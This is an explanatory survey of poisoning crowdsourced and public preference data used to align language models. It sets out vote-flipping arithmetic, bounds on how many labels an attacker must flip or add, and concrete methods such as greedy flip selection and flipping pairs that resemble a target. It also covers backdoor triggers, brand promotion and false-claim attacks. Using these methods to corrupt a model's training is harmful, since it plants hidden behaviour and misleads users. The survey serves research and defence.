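# Poisoning crowdsourced and public preference data: what attackers can do at each level of knowledge

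## How open feedback trains a model and what an attacker can know about it

Preference data record which of two responses a person preferred, or whether a person approved of a single response. Developers use them to adjust language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, after those models have learned to write from a large body of text. Many of the people who supply these judgements are outsiders, such as contractors, contributors to public datasets, visitors to comparison websites and customers who press a thumbs-up button. Some may answer dishonestly. Poisoning means supplying or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Researchers study what a dishonest contributor can achieve by poisoning preference data, and how much it helps to know the developer's data, model or training method.

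Preference data are used in only one part of a modern model's training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes three kinds. In instruction tuning, the model imitates sample answers. Preference tuning mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to write down as a rule. The third kind is reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. It uses no outside preference labels, so, as *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out, an attacker cannot poison it through them. Developers also let AI models do some of the judging, but Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

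### From a click to a changed model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used paid labelling to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, selecting them with a screening test. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs. Four responses make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so one dishonest ranking could add as many as 36 slanted comparisons to the dataset. OpenAI used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses as the raters would. The language model, called the "policy", then wrote responses to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and training pushed the policy towards responses with high scores. No human labelled anything in that last stage, so the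 contractors' rankings affected the finished model only through the reward model.

Today large developers usually buy such labels from vendors, who deliver them in weekly batches, and Lambert expects buyers to throw out more of the early batches for poor quality. It is not hard to get into the vendors' workforces. According to Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, an attacker can sign up on a marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, take a job at an outsourcing firm, or pay existing annotators. Some annotators write the prompts as well as choosing between responses, as they did for the data that the AI company Anthropic published from its early work. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) assumes an attacker who does both.

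A developer who uses a public dataset doesn't need to hire annotators. They download a file in which each row holds a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and train on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) remark in *Direct Preference Optimization* that in practice one would like to reuse such datasets instead of gathering new judgements. Cost is a good reason to do so, since a small contract with a vendor is about $500,000, according to Lambert. Whoever writes a row of a public dataset controls all three of its fields. Smaller teams and open models are probably more exposed to this risk, because preference tuning works best on responses from the model being trained or a closely related one, which gives the largest developers a reason to collect their own data.

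*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used feedback from its users to train a chatbot. Users of Meta AI can press and hold a response to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The team assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a model to predict the probability of a heart. They then trained the chatbot on that probability along with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that gave the most weight to hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. It also picked up a habit of signing off with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", an example of how a slight pattern in users' clicks can become a fixed behaviour without any attacker.

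Han and colleagues knew that some feedback was adversarial, but they left it in without major filtering and relied on the safety score to limit the damage. Other companies have also trained on clicks. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* reports that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. Comparison sites such as Arena, where visitors vote between two models' answers, collect judgements in the pairwise form that a reward model needs. Outsiders often can't tell whether clicks on a given button are used for training, since some companies use them only to measure how their models are doing.

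### What a vote does to a score

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each response a score r. The Bradley-Terry model then sets the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B at

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the scores matters. Adding the same amount to both changes nothing.

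To fit the scores to data, the developer minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the recorded choices. For one pair it is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the reward model scores the two responses equally, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the other and rises to 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss and cannot distinguish sincere choices from malicious ones.

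Suppose 100 raters compare the same two responses and 80 prefer A. The loss over all 100 votes is smallest when the model's probability for A equals the observed share, 0.8, which means A's score exceeds B's by ln(80/20), or about 1.39. If an attacker flips 10 of A's votes, the split becomes 70 to 30 and the gap shrinks to about 0.85. Flipping 30 votes brings the gap to zero, and flipping 31 gives B the higher score, with 51 votes to A's 49.

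An attacker who can only add new votes needs 61 to get the same reversal, because flipping a vote changes the margin by two and adding one changes it by only one.

Real datasets seldom look like this. In Anthropic's data each pair got a single label, and the reward model is a neural network that applies what it learns from one pair to similar pairs. Honest votes about thousands of ordinary questions protect the scores of ordinary answers quite well but do little for an obscure subject. If ten pairs in a dataset of 100,000 concern some small firm, and the attacker labelled all ten, there are no honest votes about that firm to counter them. The formula alone would widen the gap without limit, but developers usually pass over the data only once, and this limits the gap, as does whatever the network learns from other pairs. An attacker's share of the whole dataset can therefore be a poor guide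 to their influence on one topic.

### Four ways to use the data

Classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes that kind of response slightly more or less likely. Training maximises the score minus a penalty, β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, π_ref is the same probability under the model before this stage, and β sets how strongly drift from that earlier model is penalised. PPO makes poisoning harder because the poisoned reward model can reward only responses that the policy writes. Rando and Tramèr stress that the attacker neither chooses nor labels the responses in this phase.

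In Best-of-N, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines it, the policy writes N candidate responses to a user's question, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This does not change the policy, so a poisoned reward model can only choose among answers the policy already produces. If the attacker's preferred answer turns up once in 100 draws and N is 4, it is available to choose in about 4% of cases. The same paper proves that a reward model which ranks every response correctly is always optimal for Best-of-N, but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. So a fall in a reward model's accuracy, which is what some poisoning studies measure, is probably a better guide to the effect on Best-of-N than to the effect on a policy after PPO. The two methods are not entirely separate, though. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*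 (2022) treats them as alternative ways to push up the same score, and finds that both can raise the score while real quality falls. Meta's team used best-of-4 during training, and trained the policy to imitate the winning responses.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs no separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces the score r with β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), so that minimising the loss changes the policy itself. Each pair raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how wrong the policy currently is about the pair. In the example of the 100 raters, if the policy already favours A by the fitted gap of 1.39, a vote for A has weight 0.2 and a vote for B has weight 0.8. A label flipped from A to B therefore has four times the weight of an honest vote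 for A, because it contradicts what the model has learned.

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) trains a model on single approvals and disapprovals, such as those from a thumbs button. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed it because such data are cheaper and more abundant than pairs. The method takes the score log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), subtracts a reference point z₀ that measures how far the policy has drifted overall, and pushes the result up for approved responses and down for disapproved ones. The push shrinks towards zero when the score is extreme in either direction. A malicious thumbs-up therefore has little effect on a response the model has firmly learned to avoid, but much more on one whose score is near z₀. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack built around this property.

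Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved that when votes conflict, DPO can leave the minority's answer (B) more probable than the majority's (A) if the original model already favoured B strongly enough. At β = 0.1 and a vote of 80 to 20, the original model would have to be about a million times as likely to write B as A. Flipping ten votes to B lowers that threshold to about 4,800, and at 51 to 49 it is only 1.5. An attacker who backs an answer the model already favours can therefore succeed without a majority of the votes. A KTO update on the same votes moves the model towards the majority's answer, provided the developer weights approvals and disapprovals equally.

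### Four levels of knowledge

An attacker with *minimal knowledge* knows only that a company collects feedback and may use it. An attacker with *recipe knowledge* also knows roughly how the feedback is used, for example that the developer applies DPO or reuses prompts from the labelling stage in the PPO stage. Rando and Tramèr's attack assumes that prompts are reused, because otherwise the policy might never be trained on the attacker's prompts. An attacker with *data knowledge* can also read some or all of the preference data. An attacker with *full knowledge* has the data, the model architecture and the training objective. The attacker in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) has full knowledge, and calculates how flipping the label on each pair in the dataset would shift training before choosing which labels to change.

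What an attacker knows depends partly on how they gain access. Anyone can read a public dataset, though they may not know who will train on it. A contractor sees the labelling instructions and some of the data. A customer who rates responses with a thumbs button starts out knowing almost nothing, but can read Meta's public paper, which amounts to a recipe for training on such feedback.

Computer-security papers instead classify attackers as white-box, grey-box or black-box. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the architecture, parameters and training data, a black-box attacker as one who can only query the system and see its output, and a grey-box attacker as anyone in between. Studies of preference poisoning use these terms differently. Wu and colleagues apply them separately to the model and the data,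 and their "black-box data" attacker still knows, and can modify, a subset of the dataset. Hillel and colleagues use "black-box" for a limit on the attacker's actions, where a user can pick prompts and votes but cannot write the responses. "Black-box" can therefore describe either an attacker who knows part of the dataset and flips its labels or an ordinary chatbot user.

| Level | What the attacker knows | Usual term | Example |
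|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Feedback is collected and may be used | Black-box | A customer who has read a chatbot's terms of use |
| Recipe | Also the training method in outline | Black-box or grey-box | Rando and Tramèr's annotator, who counts on the reuse of prompts |
| Data | Also some or all of the preference data | Grey-box; "black-box data" in Wu and colleagues if only part is known | Someone who has downloaded a public dataset |
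| Full | Data, architecture and training objective | White-box | Yang and colleagues' attacker |

### Access, budget and goal

What an attacker knows is separate from its access, meaning what it can change. Wu and colleagues let the attacker only flip labels, reasoning that the developer usually chooses the items to compare in advance. Rando and Tramèr's attacker is an annotator who writes prompts and labels the responses. Someone who slips rows into a public dataset writes the prompts, responses and labels. Meta's users had unusually narrow access. They could add a heart to a response, but the training data counted every response without one as a zero, so they could vote against a response only by withholding a heart.

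An attacker's budget is the number of labels, pairs or votes they control. It should be stated as both a count and a share, since 500 pairs are 5% of a dataset of 10,000 but 0.05% of a dataset of a million. In practice, money and effort limit the budget, because an attacker can maintain only so many fake accounts, reach only so many devices with malware, and afford to bribe only so many annotators.

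Attackers' goals also differ. In Wu and colleagues' work, the attacker wants to promote or demote particular outputs. Rando and Tramèr study an attacker who wants a backdoor, harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret word. Hillel and colleagues try, among other things, to make a model repeat a false claim. Yang and colleagues set the most demanding goal, which requires the trained model to match a complete policy within a small error. Zhao and colleagues also describe untargeted attacks, which only aim to make a system worse. Because each goal has its own test of success, success rates for different goals are not directly comparable.

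Two invented attackers show why it is hard to judge the value of knowledge by comparing attacks that also differ in other ways. Vera has full knowledge. She can flip 50 labels in a dataset of 10,000, and she wants the model to recommend one brand of running shoe. She succeeds in 40% of tests. Tom has minimal knowledge. He adds 500 pairs he wrote himself to a dataset of the same size, and he wants the model to give a false founding date for a small museum. He succeeds in 90% of tests. Tom may have done better because he controlled ten times as many pairs, wrote the responses himself, and picked a subject on which no honest rater had voted. His higher success rate therefore doesn't show that knowledge is useless or harmful. Measuring how much Vera's knowledge helped would require repeating her attack with the same 50 flips and the same shoe, but choosing the pairs without using what she knows.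 Few studies make that kind of comparison.

### Why a false preference is hard to spot

A moderator can look up a date that seems false, but has no reference against which to check a preference. Wu and colleagues argue that even manual screening cannot reliably identify poisoned labels, since any suspicious label may be an honest but unusual opinion. Lambert notes that "chosen" means only that a response was judged better than the alternative, and that both responses may be right or both wrong.

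Honest raters also disagree often. InstructGPT's trained labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If one of them deliberately flipped 5% of their labels, that person's agreement with colleagues would drop to about 70.3%, on simple assumptions. A second group, whom OpenAI recruited from the same vendors without a screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. The difference between these two honest groups is about twice the drop that the attacker would cause.

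The difficulty is smaller when a preference depends partly on a checkable fact. If the chosen response gives a wrong sum, a program can flag the pair regardless of the rater's motives. For mathematics and tasks with explicit formatting rules, developers can generate comparisons automatically, without outside votes. They need outside raters most for judging tone, tact and helpfulness, where there are no reference answers to check against.

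## Theory: how many labels a fully informed attacker must change

An attacker with full knowledge can use simple arithmetic to calculate the effect of flipping one of 100 votes on a single pair. The calculation is harder for a whole dataset, because one set of parameters has to fit every pair and a flip on one pair also changes the scores of others. Yang and colleagues calculated the effect for a simplified version of DPO and derived a minimum number of flips needed to reach any target policy.

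### What one flip does

Their policy is log-linear. Each response y to a prompt x has a list of features ψ(x, y), numbers that describe it, scaled so that the list's norm (its geometric length) is at most 1. The policy multiplies the features by its parameters θ, adds up the results and turns the totals into probabilities:

π(y|x) = exp(ψ(x, y)·θ) / Σ exp(ψ(x, y′)·θ),

where the sum runs over all possible responses y′. Roughly speaking, this is a language model in which only the last layer still learns.

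For a pair in which the rater chose response A over response B, let d = ψ(x, A) − ψ(x, B) be the difference between their features, and let θ_ref be the reference model's parameters. The denominator in the formula is the same for A and B, so it cancels, and the gap between their DPO scores is u = β d·(θ − θ_ref).

The gradient of a loss lists how steeply the loss rises with each parameter. Training moves the parameters the opposite way until the gradient is zero. For this pair:

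- If the label favours A, the loss is −log σ(u) and its gradient is −β σ(−u) d.
- If the label favours B, the loss is −log σ(−u) and its gradient is +β σ(u) d.
- Flipping the label from A to B therefore changes the gradient by β [σ(u) + σ(−u)] d = β d.

The last step holds because σ(u) and σ(−u) always add up to 1. The current parameters entered only through u, which cancels, so the result doesn't depend on them. In the example of the 100 raters, votes for A and B had weights of 0.2 and 0.8, so flipping a vote from A to B removed a push of 0.2 towards A and added a push of 0.8 towards B, a total of 1. For an undecided policy, both weights would be 0.5, and the total would again be 1.

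### From one flip to a chosen policy

The attacker picks a target policy with parameters θ† and computes g†, the gradient of the honest dataset's loss at θ†. If g† is zero, training on the honest data would already end at θ†. Otherwise, the attacker looks for a set of labels to flip whose shifts to the gradient add up to −g†, so that the gradient at θ† becomes zero.

Yang and colleagues' loss includes a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖², for moving away from the reference parameters. The penalty makes the loss strongly convex, meaning its curvature is at least some m > 0 in every direction. Such a loss has a single lowest point, so if the flipped labels make the gradient zero at θ†, training on them must end there. If the flips instead leave a gradient of norm ε at θ†, the trained parameters lie within ε/m of θ†.

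The minimum number of flips follows quickly. Since each feature list has norm at most 1, d has norm at most 2, and one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. Hence

number of flips ≥ ‖g†‖ / (2β).

With β = 0.1 and ‖g†‖ = 20, the attacker must flip at least 20/0.2 = 100 labels. If the attacker can accept a leftover gradient of norm 2, the minimum is 90.

One hundred flips are enough only if every shift has the greatest possible norm and all of them point the same way. Yang and colleagues refine the bound using coherence, μ, which is the greatest similarity in direction between any two shifts, from 0 for shifts at right angles to 1 for parallel ones. They prove that K flips cannot reach the target exactly if ‖g†‖² is greater than (2β)²(K + μK(K − 1)). In the example, the minimum number of flips is still 100 at a coherence of 1, but rises to 112 at 0.807 and to 194 at 0.263. They measured the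 last two coherences on subsets of a real dataset.

The norm of g† tends to grow with the dataset because the loss is a sum over pairs. If the dataset contained ten copies of every honest pair, the data's contribution to g† would be ten times as large. Collecting ten times as many pairs of the same kind has much the same effect, so if the minimum is 100 flips for 10,000 pairs, it will be roughly 1,000 for 100,000 pairs, or 1% in both cases. Minimising the average loss instead of the sum doesn't change the count, because it shrinks g† and each flip's shift by the same factor.

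An honest pair does not protect against a given target, however, if the honest and target policies give its two responses the same score difference. Honest training ends at a zero gradient, so g† is only the change in the gradient between that endpoint and θ†, and such a pair contributes nothing to it. A target that differs from the honest policy only on one obscure firm can therefore still require few label changes as the dataset grows, provided the new pairs concern other subjects and the features separate those subjects from the firm.

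Yang and colleagues also point out that a smaller β weakens each flip. But β also multiplies the gradient of every honest pair, so g† shrinks for a given target. Lowering β probably gives little protection unless the λ penalty makes up most of g†.

### Finding the labels

Even with the bound, the attacker does not know which labels to flip or whether any set of flips will work. A dataset of n pairs allows 2ⁿ sets of flips, so an attacker can reach only a finite number of policies exactly. The search resembles the subset-sum problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total. It is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in n. There are about 100 million ways to choose 7 labels out of 50, and about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose 10 out of 401. But worst-case hardness does not guarantee that a particular dataset is hard to attack, and Yang and colleagues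 offer two algorithms that often succeed.

Their Binary-Aware Lattice Attack first treats each label as if an attacker could flip it any whole number of times. The possible shifts then form a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, which standard methods can search for a point near −g†. LLL reduction describes the grid with shorter, more nearly perpendicular vectors, and Babai's algorithm rounds to a nearby grid point one coordinate at a time. A penalty on each flip discourages solutions that flip the same label more than once. If the penalty is too large, the method flips too few labels, and Yang and colleagues prove that no single penalty suits every dataset.

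The Binary Matching Pursuit Attack is greedy. It picks the label whose shift lines up best with −g†, subtracts that shift from −g†, and repeats the step on the remainder until the remainder is small or the budget runs out. It never reverses a choice, so it can go wrong when many shifts point in similar directions.

Yang and colleagues tested both algorithms on Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset. They passed 20,000 pairs through DistilBERT, a small language model, with its weights frozen, and trained a log-linear policy on the resulting 768 features with β = 1. For each test, they picked random labels and used the combined shift from flipping them as the target. With 50 pairs and 7 flips, both algorithms found exactly the right labels. The lattice method took 0.69 seconds and the greedy one 0.00014. A policy retrained on the flipped labels differed from the clean policy by 0.224,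 about 19 times the 0.012 distance between attacked policies and their targets.

The experiment on 401 pairs with 10 flips used only the greedy algorithm. It found more of the right labels in a subset chosen for low coherence (0.263) than in a random one (0.807). Yet the retrained policy's distance from the target changed little even when the algorithm chose some wrong labels to flip. Attackers may not need the exact set, or flipping 10 labels in 401 may make little difference on this measure.

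Every target in these tests came from a known set of flips, so a solution always existed. The results therefore show that the algorithms can find an attack if there is one, but not how often an attacker could achieve a target they actually wanted, such as praise for a brand. The seven flips were also 14% of the 50 labels, a larger share than most attackers could hope to control.

### Adding pairs instead of flipping labels

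*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who adds new pairs without changing the honest labels. The attacker knows the existing data, the reference policy and the training method, and can write pairs of responses with any desired difference in features.

An added pair has less influence as the model comes to fit it. If the target reward model scores the chosen response z points above the rejected one, the pair's pull towards the target is z/(1 + eᶻ), which is the gap multiplied by the weight that the loss still gives the pair. This pull peaks at about 0.278, when z is about 1.28, and declines for larger gaps. The attacks in the proofs repeat one well-chosen comparison many times, so a developer who removes duplicates would catch them.

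For RLHF, Nika and colleagues give numbers of pairs that are always enough. Let ω† be the parameters of a linear reward model that leads to the target policy, and n the number of existing pairs. For single-turn conversations, and with the usual penalty on drift from the reference model, the attacker needs no more than

(λ‖ω†‖² + 2n‖ω†‖) / 0.278

added pairs, where λ now penalises large reward parameters. With λ = 1, ‖ω†‖ = 1 and 10,000 existing pairs, that is about 72,000, seven times the honest data. The true requirement may be far lower, and it is zero if the honest data already lead to the target. A second version of the bound depends on β and on how far the target policy is from the reference policy. Without the drift penalty, the count depends instead on the number of possible situations and actions and on how clearly the target must beat its rivals.

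For DPO they prove a minimum as well. Apart from rounding and a small tolerance, the attacker must add at least

λ‖θ† − θ_ref‖² / 0.278 − n

pairs. With λ = 1 and a distance of 10 between the target and reference parameters, an attacker who writes the entire dataset needs about 360 pairs, and Nika and colleagues prove a matching upper limit for that case. With 10,000 honest pairs already in the file, the formula gives a negative number and rules nothing out. It subtracts n because the existing pairs might happen to favour the target.

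In these theorems, the number of added pairs that is enough for an attack grows in proportion to the original dataset, but the minimum for DPO falls as the dataset grows. They therefore don't show that an attacker needs a proportional number of added pairs, which is what Yang and colleagues cite this work as showing. The gradient argument for flips does give a minimum that can grow. At θ†, an added pair contributes a gradient of at most 2β times its weight, and the weight is below one half if the target policy already scores the chosen response higher. With β = 0.1 and ‖g†‖ = 20, an attacker who adds such pairs needs more than 200 of them, compared with at least 100 flips, the same factor of two as in a simple vote count.

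Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack than RLHF as the target moves away from the reference policy. Their theorem compares the minimum for DPO with a sufficient number for RLHF, so it is informative only when the DPO minimum is above zero. With λ = 1 and 10,000 existing pairs, that requires a distance of more than about 53 between the target and reference parameters. They argue that real targets often differ greatly from the reference policy, but they do not measure this distance in language models.

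### Getting the same reward model with fewer flips

An attacker who already has a plan for flipping labels may be able to get the same result with fewer flips. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, analyze a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. When they set the gradient of its loss to zero, the labels enter only through one total per feature: the sum, over all pairs, of the feature difference multiplied by the label. Any two sets of labels with the same totals therefore produce the same reward model.

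Suppose there is a single feature, and three pairs have differences of 1, 1 and 2, all labeled 1. Changing the first two labels to 0 lowers the sum of the differences labeled 1 from 4 to 2. Changing only the third label has the same effect, so the attacker needs one flip instead of two.

With thousands of features, Kusaka and colleagues use linear programming, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, to search for the equivalent plan with the fewest flips. The program may return fractions of a flip, which they round to whole labels, so the new reward model matches the old one only approximately. The method needs more pairs than features, since otherwise only one plan fits the totals. In simulations, it reduced the number of flips once there were about five times as many pairs as features. They also prove that adding features to a fixed set never reduces the number of flips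 needed.

They tested the method on RLHFPoison, an earlier attack that flips labels so that a model learns to write longer answers. The attack flipped 5% of the labels in two public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF with 73,907 pairs and HH-RLHF with 160,800. They trained whole language models with DPO, although the theory assumes fixed features, and compared their answer lengths with those of a model trained on clean labels.

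| Dataset | Model | Features | Reduction in flips | Extra length, original attack | Extra length, fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 3,072 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7b | 4,096 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13b | 5,120 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 3,072 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-7b | 4,096 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
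| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-13b | 5,120 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

The largest reduction on HH-RLHF was from about 8,040 flipped labels to 5,600. As the theory predicts, the reductions were greater on the larger dataset and for models with fewer features. There was no reduction on a third dataset, which had only 3,820 pairs.

With fewer flips, the attack on HH-RLHF lost part of its effect on all three models, including about half on Phi-3.5-mini. A smaller attack should have a smaller effect, so a fairer test would have included the original attack with the same reduced number of flips. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much the attacker gained by knowing the features. The method also assumes that the attacker can choose any label in the dataset, whereas a hired annotator can change only the labels on the pairs they receive.

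### Starting with no knowledge

In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied how much an attacker loses by starting out ignorant. They used ordinary reinforcement learning, without human comparisons, in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and receives a numerical reward after each action. The attacker can change any reward before the agent receives it, and wants the agent to learn a target policy.

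At first, this attacker does not know the rewards, how actions change the state, or the agent's learning algorithm. They assume only that the agent learns efficiently, so that the share of its bad choices shrinks towards zero. Many agents learn the same task one after another, and the attacker uses the early ones to explore. During this stage, the attacker replaces every reward with 0 or 1, chosen by a coin toss. No action then has a higher reward on average than any other, so an efficient learner has to keep trying them all, and the attacker records the true rewards and the state each action led to.

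Once the attacker has enough records, it lists the environments that fit the observations and calculates reward changes that make the target policy the best in all of them. These changes leave the rewards for the target policy's actions as they are, so from then on the attacker changes a reward only when an agent takes an action that the target policy would not.

Rakhsha and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average cost per step for an attacker who starts without full information. The exploration cost per step falls roughly in proportion to (log L)/L as the number of agents, L, grows. The remaining cost exceeds the limit for the best fully informed attack by a margin that the attacker sets in advance, and halving this margin takes about four times as many observations. With enough agents, this attacker therefore does nearly as well as a fully informed one. An attacker who has already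 watched other agents learn can skip the exploration.

This works because the attacker can watch the learner and react. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) show that watching also helps an attacker who knows the environment and the algorithm from the start. Their victim uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state. An attack that responds to changes in this table can make the learner adopt the target policy in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, while one that ignores them can take exponentially many. The faster attack has to make larger changes to the rewards, and its guarantee covers targets that involve only a few states. Zhang and colleagues also calculate a threshold for the size of reward changes, below which even an attacker with full knowledge who watches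 the learner must fail.

Some environments are hard to poison even for a fully informed attacker. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test to identify them when rewards and transitions are linear in known features. In these environments, the amount of poisoning needed to force the target policy on a standard learner grows in proportion to the length of training. The proofs cover only informed attackers, and the evidence for uninformed ones is experimental.

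Contributors of preference data can rarely watch a model learn. Someone who adds pairs to a public file makes every change before training starts. A chatbot's users can partly follow its learning if the company retrains it repeatedly, because they can question each new version and adjust their votes. But Rakhsha and colleagues' 2021 theorem assumes an attacker who can rewrite every reward, so it does not apply to these users, who control only a small part of the feedback.

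### What remains unproved for large neural models

In a large neural model the features change during training. Yang and colleagues show that flipping a label still shifts the gradient by an exact amount, but this amount now depends on the current parameters. An attacker could calculate the shifts at the target with a separate pass through the network for every pair, but the shifts would be different at every earlier point in training. The minimum of ‖g†‖/(2β) also no longer holds, because it assumes features with a norm of at most 1 and a neural network's gradients have no such limit. A developer who calculated a minimum of 100 could not conclude that 99 flips were harmless. Variants of DPO designed to tolerate wrong labels would need a separate calculation.

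The loss of a neural network is not strongly convex, so a zero gradient at the target means only that training could stop there. Where it does stop depends on the starting weights, the order of the data and the number of passes. Even a log-linear policy can lack the guarantee, since the original DPO has no λ penalty. Similarly, when the features can change, several reward functions may fit the poisoned labels equally well, and Kusaka and colleagues can prove only that the attacker's choice is among them. If the developer trains a separate reward model, the attack must also still work after PPO, but Yang and colleagues' guarantees cover only the reward model.

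The proofs about preference data also assume that the attacker has nearly complete knowledge or control. Yang and colleagues' attacker knows the features exactly, Kusaka and colleagues' has the labelled dataset and knows the structure of the reward function, and Nika and colleagues' can write a response to fit any feature difference. None of their theorems gives the number of flips or added pairs needed by an attacker who has read only half the data or has to guess the features from a different model. For neural reward models, experiments have to measure how much such gaps in knowledge hinder the attacker.

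## Label-flipping experiments that vary what the attacker knows

In their experiments, Wu and colleagues varied what the attacker knew while keeping the attacker's goal and number of flips fixed. The attacker can only flip labels and tries to promote or demote one outcome. Wu and colleagues use "outcome" to mean whatever the raters compare, such as a chatbot's response, a product review or a short movement by a simulated robot.

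The success rate of a promotion attack is the share of outcomes that the poisoned reward model scores no higher than the target. Wu and colleagues targeted the outcome that scored lowest in a model trained on honest labels, which is the hardest one to promote. A success rate of 50% means that the flips moved the target to about the middle of the ranking, and 100% means that they moved it to the top. For demotion attacks, they targeted the highest-scoring outcome.

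### Calculating which labels to flip

Their gradient-based attack estimates the effect of every possible flip. Let the label o be 0 if the rater preferred outcome x and 1 if the rater preferred y. The attack temporarily allows o to take any value in between. The loss for the pair is then

loss = −(1 − o) log σ(R(x) − R(y)) − o log σ(R(y) − R(x)),

where R is the reward model's score. Because log σ(z) − log σ(−z) = z, raising o by a small amount Δo changes the loss by Δo (R(x) − R(y)). The gradient changes by Δo (∇R(x) − ∇R(y)), where ∇R is the gradient of a score.

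Yang and colleagues' attacker used a similar shift to make the gradient zero at a policy chosen in advance. Wu and colleagues' attacker has no such endpoint and must estimate where training will finish. The estimate uses the Hessian H, a table of how each part of the gradient changes with each parameter:

Δθ ≈ H⁻¹ (∇R(y) − ∇R(x)) Δo.

The parameter change Δθ gives the change in the target's score relative to the average outcome. The attacker flips the labels with the largest estimated effects, up to the budget.

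In a neural network, this estimate depends on the random starting weights, which the attacker does not know. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with many sets of random starting weights and averaged the results. Another version, which trained the network before making the calculation, had almost no success on the simulated robots, probably because it was too sensitive to the starting weights.

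The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ for a model with 7 billion parameters, so Wu and colleagues did not try the gradient-based attack on a language model. To run it on images and review text, they first had to compress the inputs.

### Flipping the lookalikes

Their other family of attacks, which they call rank-by-distance, needs no such calculation. To promote a target, the attacker ranks the pairs by how closely the losing outcome resembles it and flips the labels on the closest ones. Many outcomes similar to the target are then labeled as winners, so the reward model raises the target's score too. Vera, the invented attacker with 50 flips and a running shoe to promote, would flip the 50 pairs whose rejected answer is most like the recommendation she wants. To demote a target, the attacker instead flips the pairs whose winning outcome most resembles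 it.

Wu and colleagues measured resemblance in three ways that require different amounts of knowledge. Two use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text or an image.

| Measure | What it compares | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Feature distance | Raw inputs, such as a robot's state, an image's pixels or a text's embedding from a public model | The pairs and their labels |
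| Reward distance | Scores from a reward model trained on clean data | The pairs, their labels and a clean reward model |
| Embedding distance | Embeddings from a reward model trained on clean data | The pairs, their labels and a clean reward model |

Anyone who can read the whole dataset can train a clean reward model on it, so attackers who use reward distance or embedding distance need the whole dataset and computing power but no knowledge of the developer's system. Feature distance doesn't require training a model. An annotator could apply the same idea by eye, voting for whichever response looks more like the target.

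### Hiding the architecture

The clearest test of architectural knowledge used three simulated robots, Reacher, Hopper and Walker2D, in the MuJoCo physics simulator. For each robot, Wu and colleagues collected 1,250 pairs of random movements and marked the one with the higher simulator reward in each pair as the winner. The attacker could flip 1% to 10% of the labels, or about 12 to 125.

The reward model was a small network with three layers and 32 units in the middle layer. An attacker with full knowledge planned the flips on a network of the same design. An attacker who did not know the design used a substitute with 16 units in the middle layer. The two attacks were about equally successful at both promotion and demotion.

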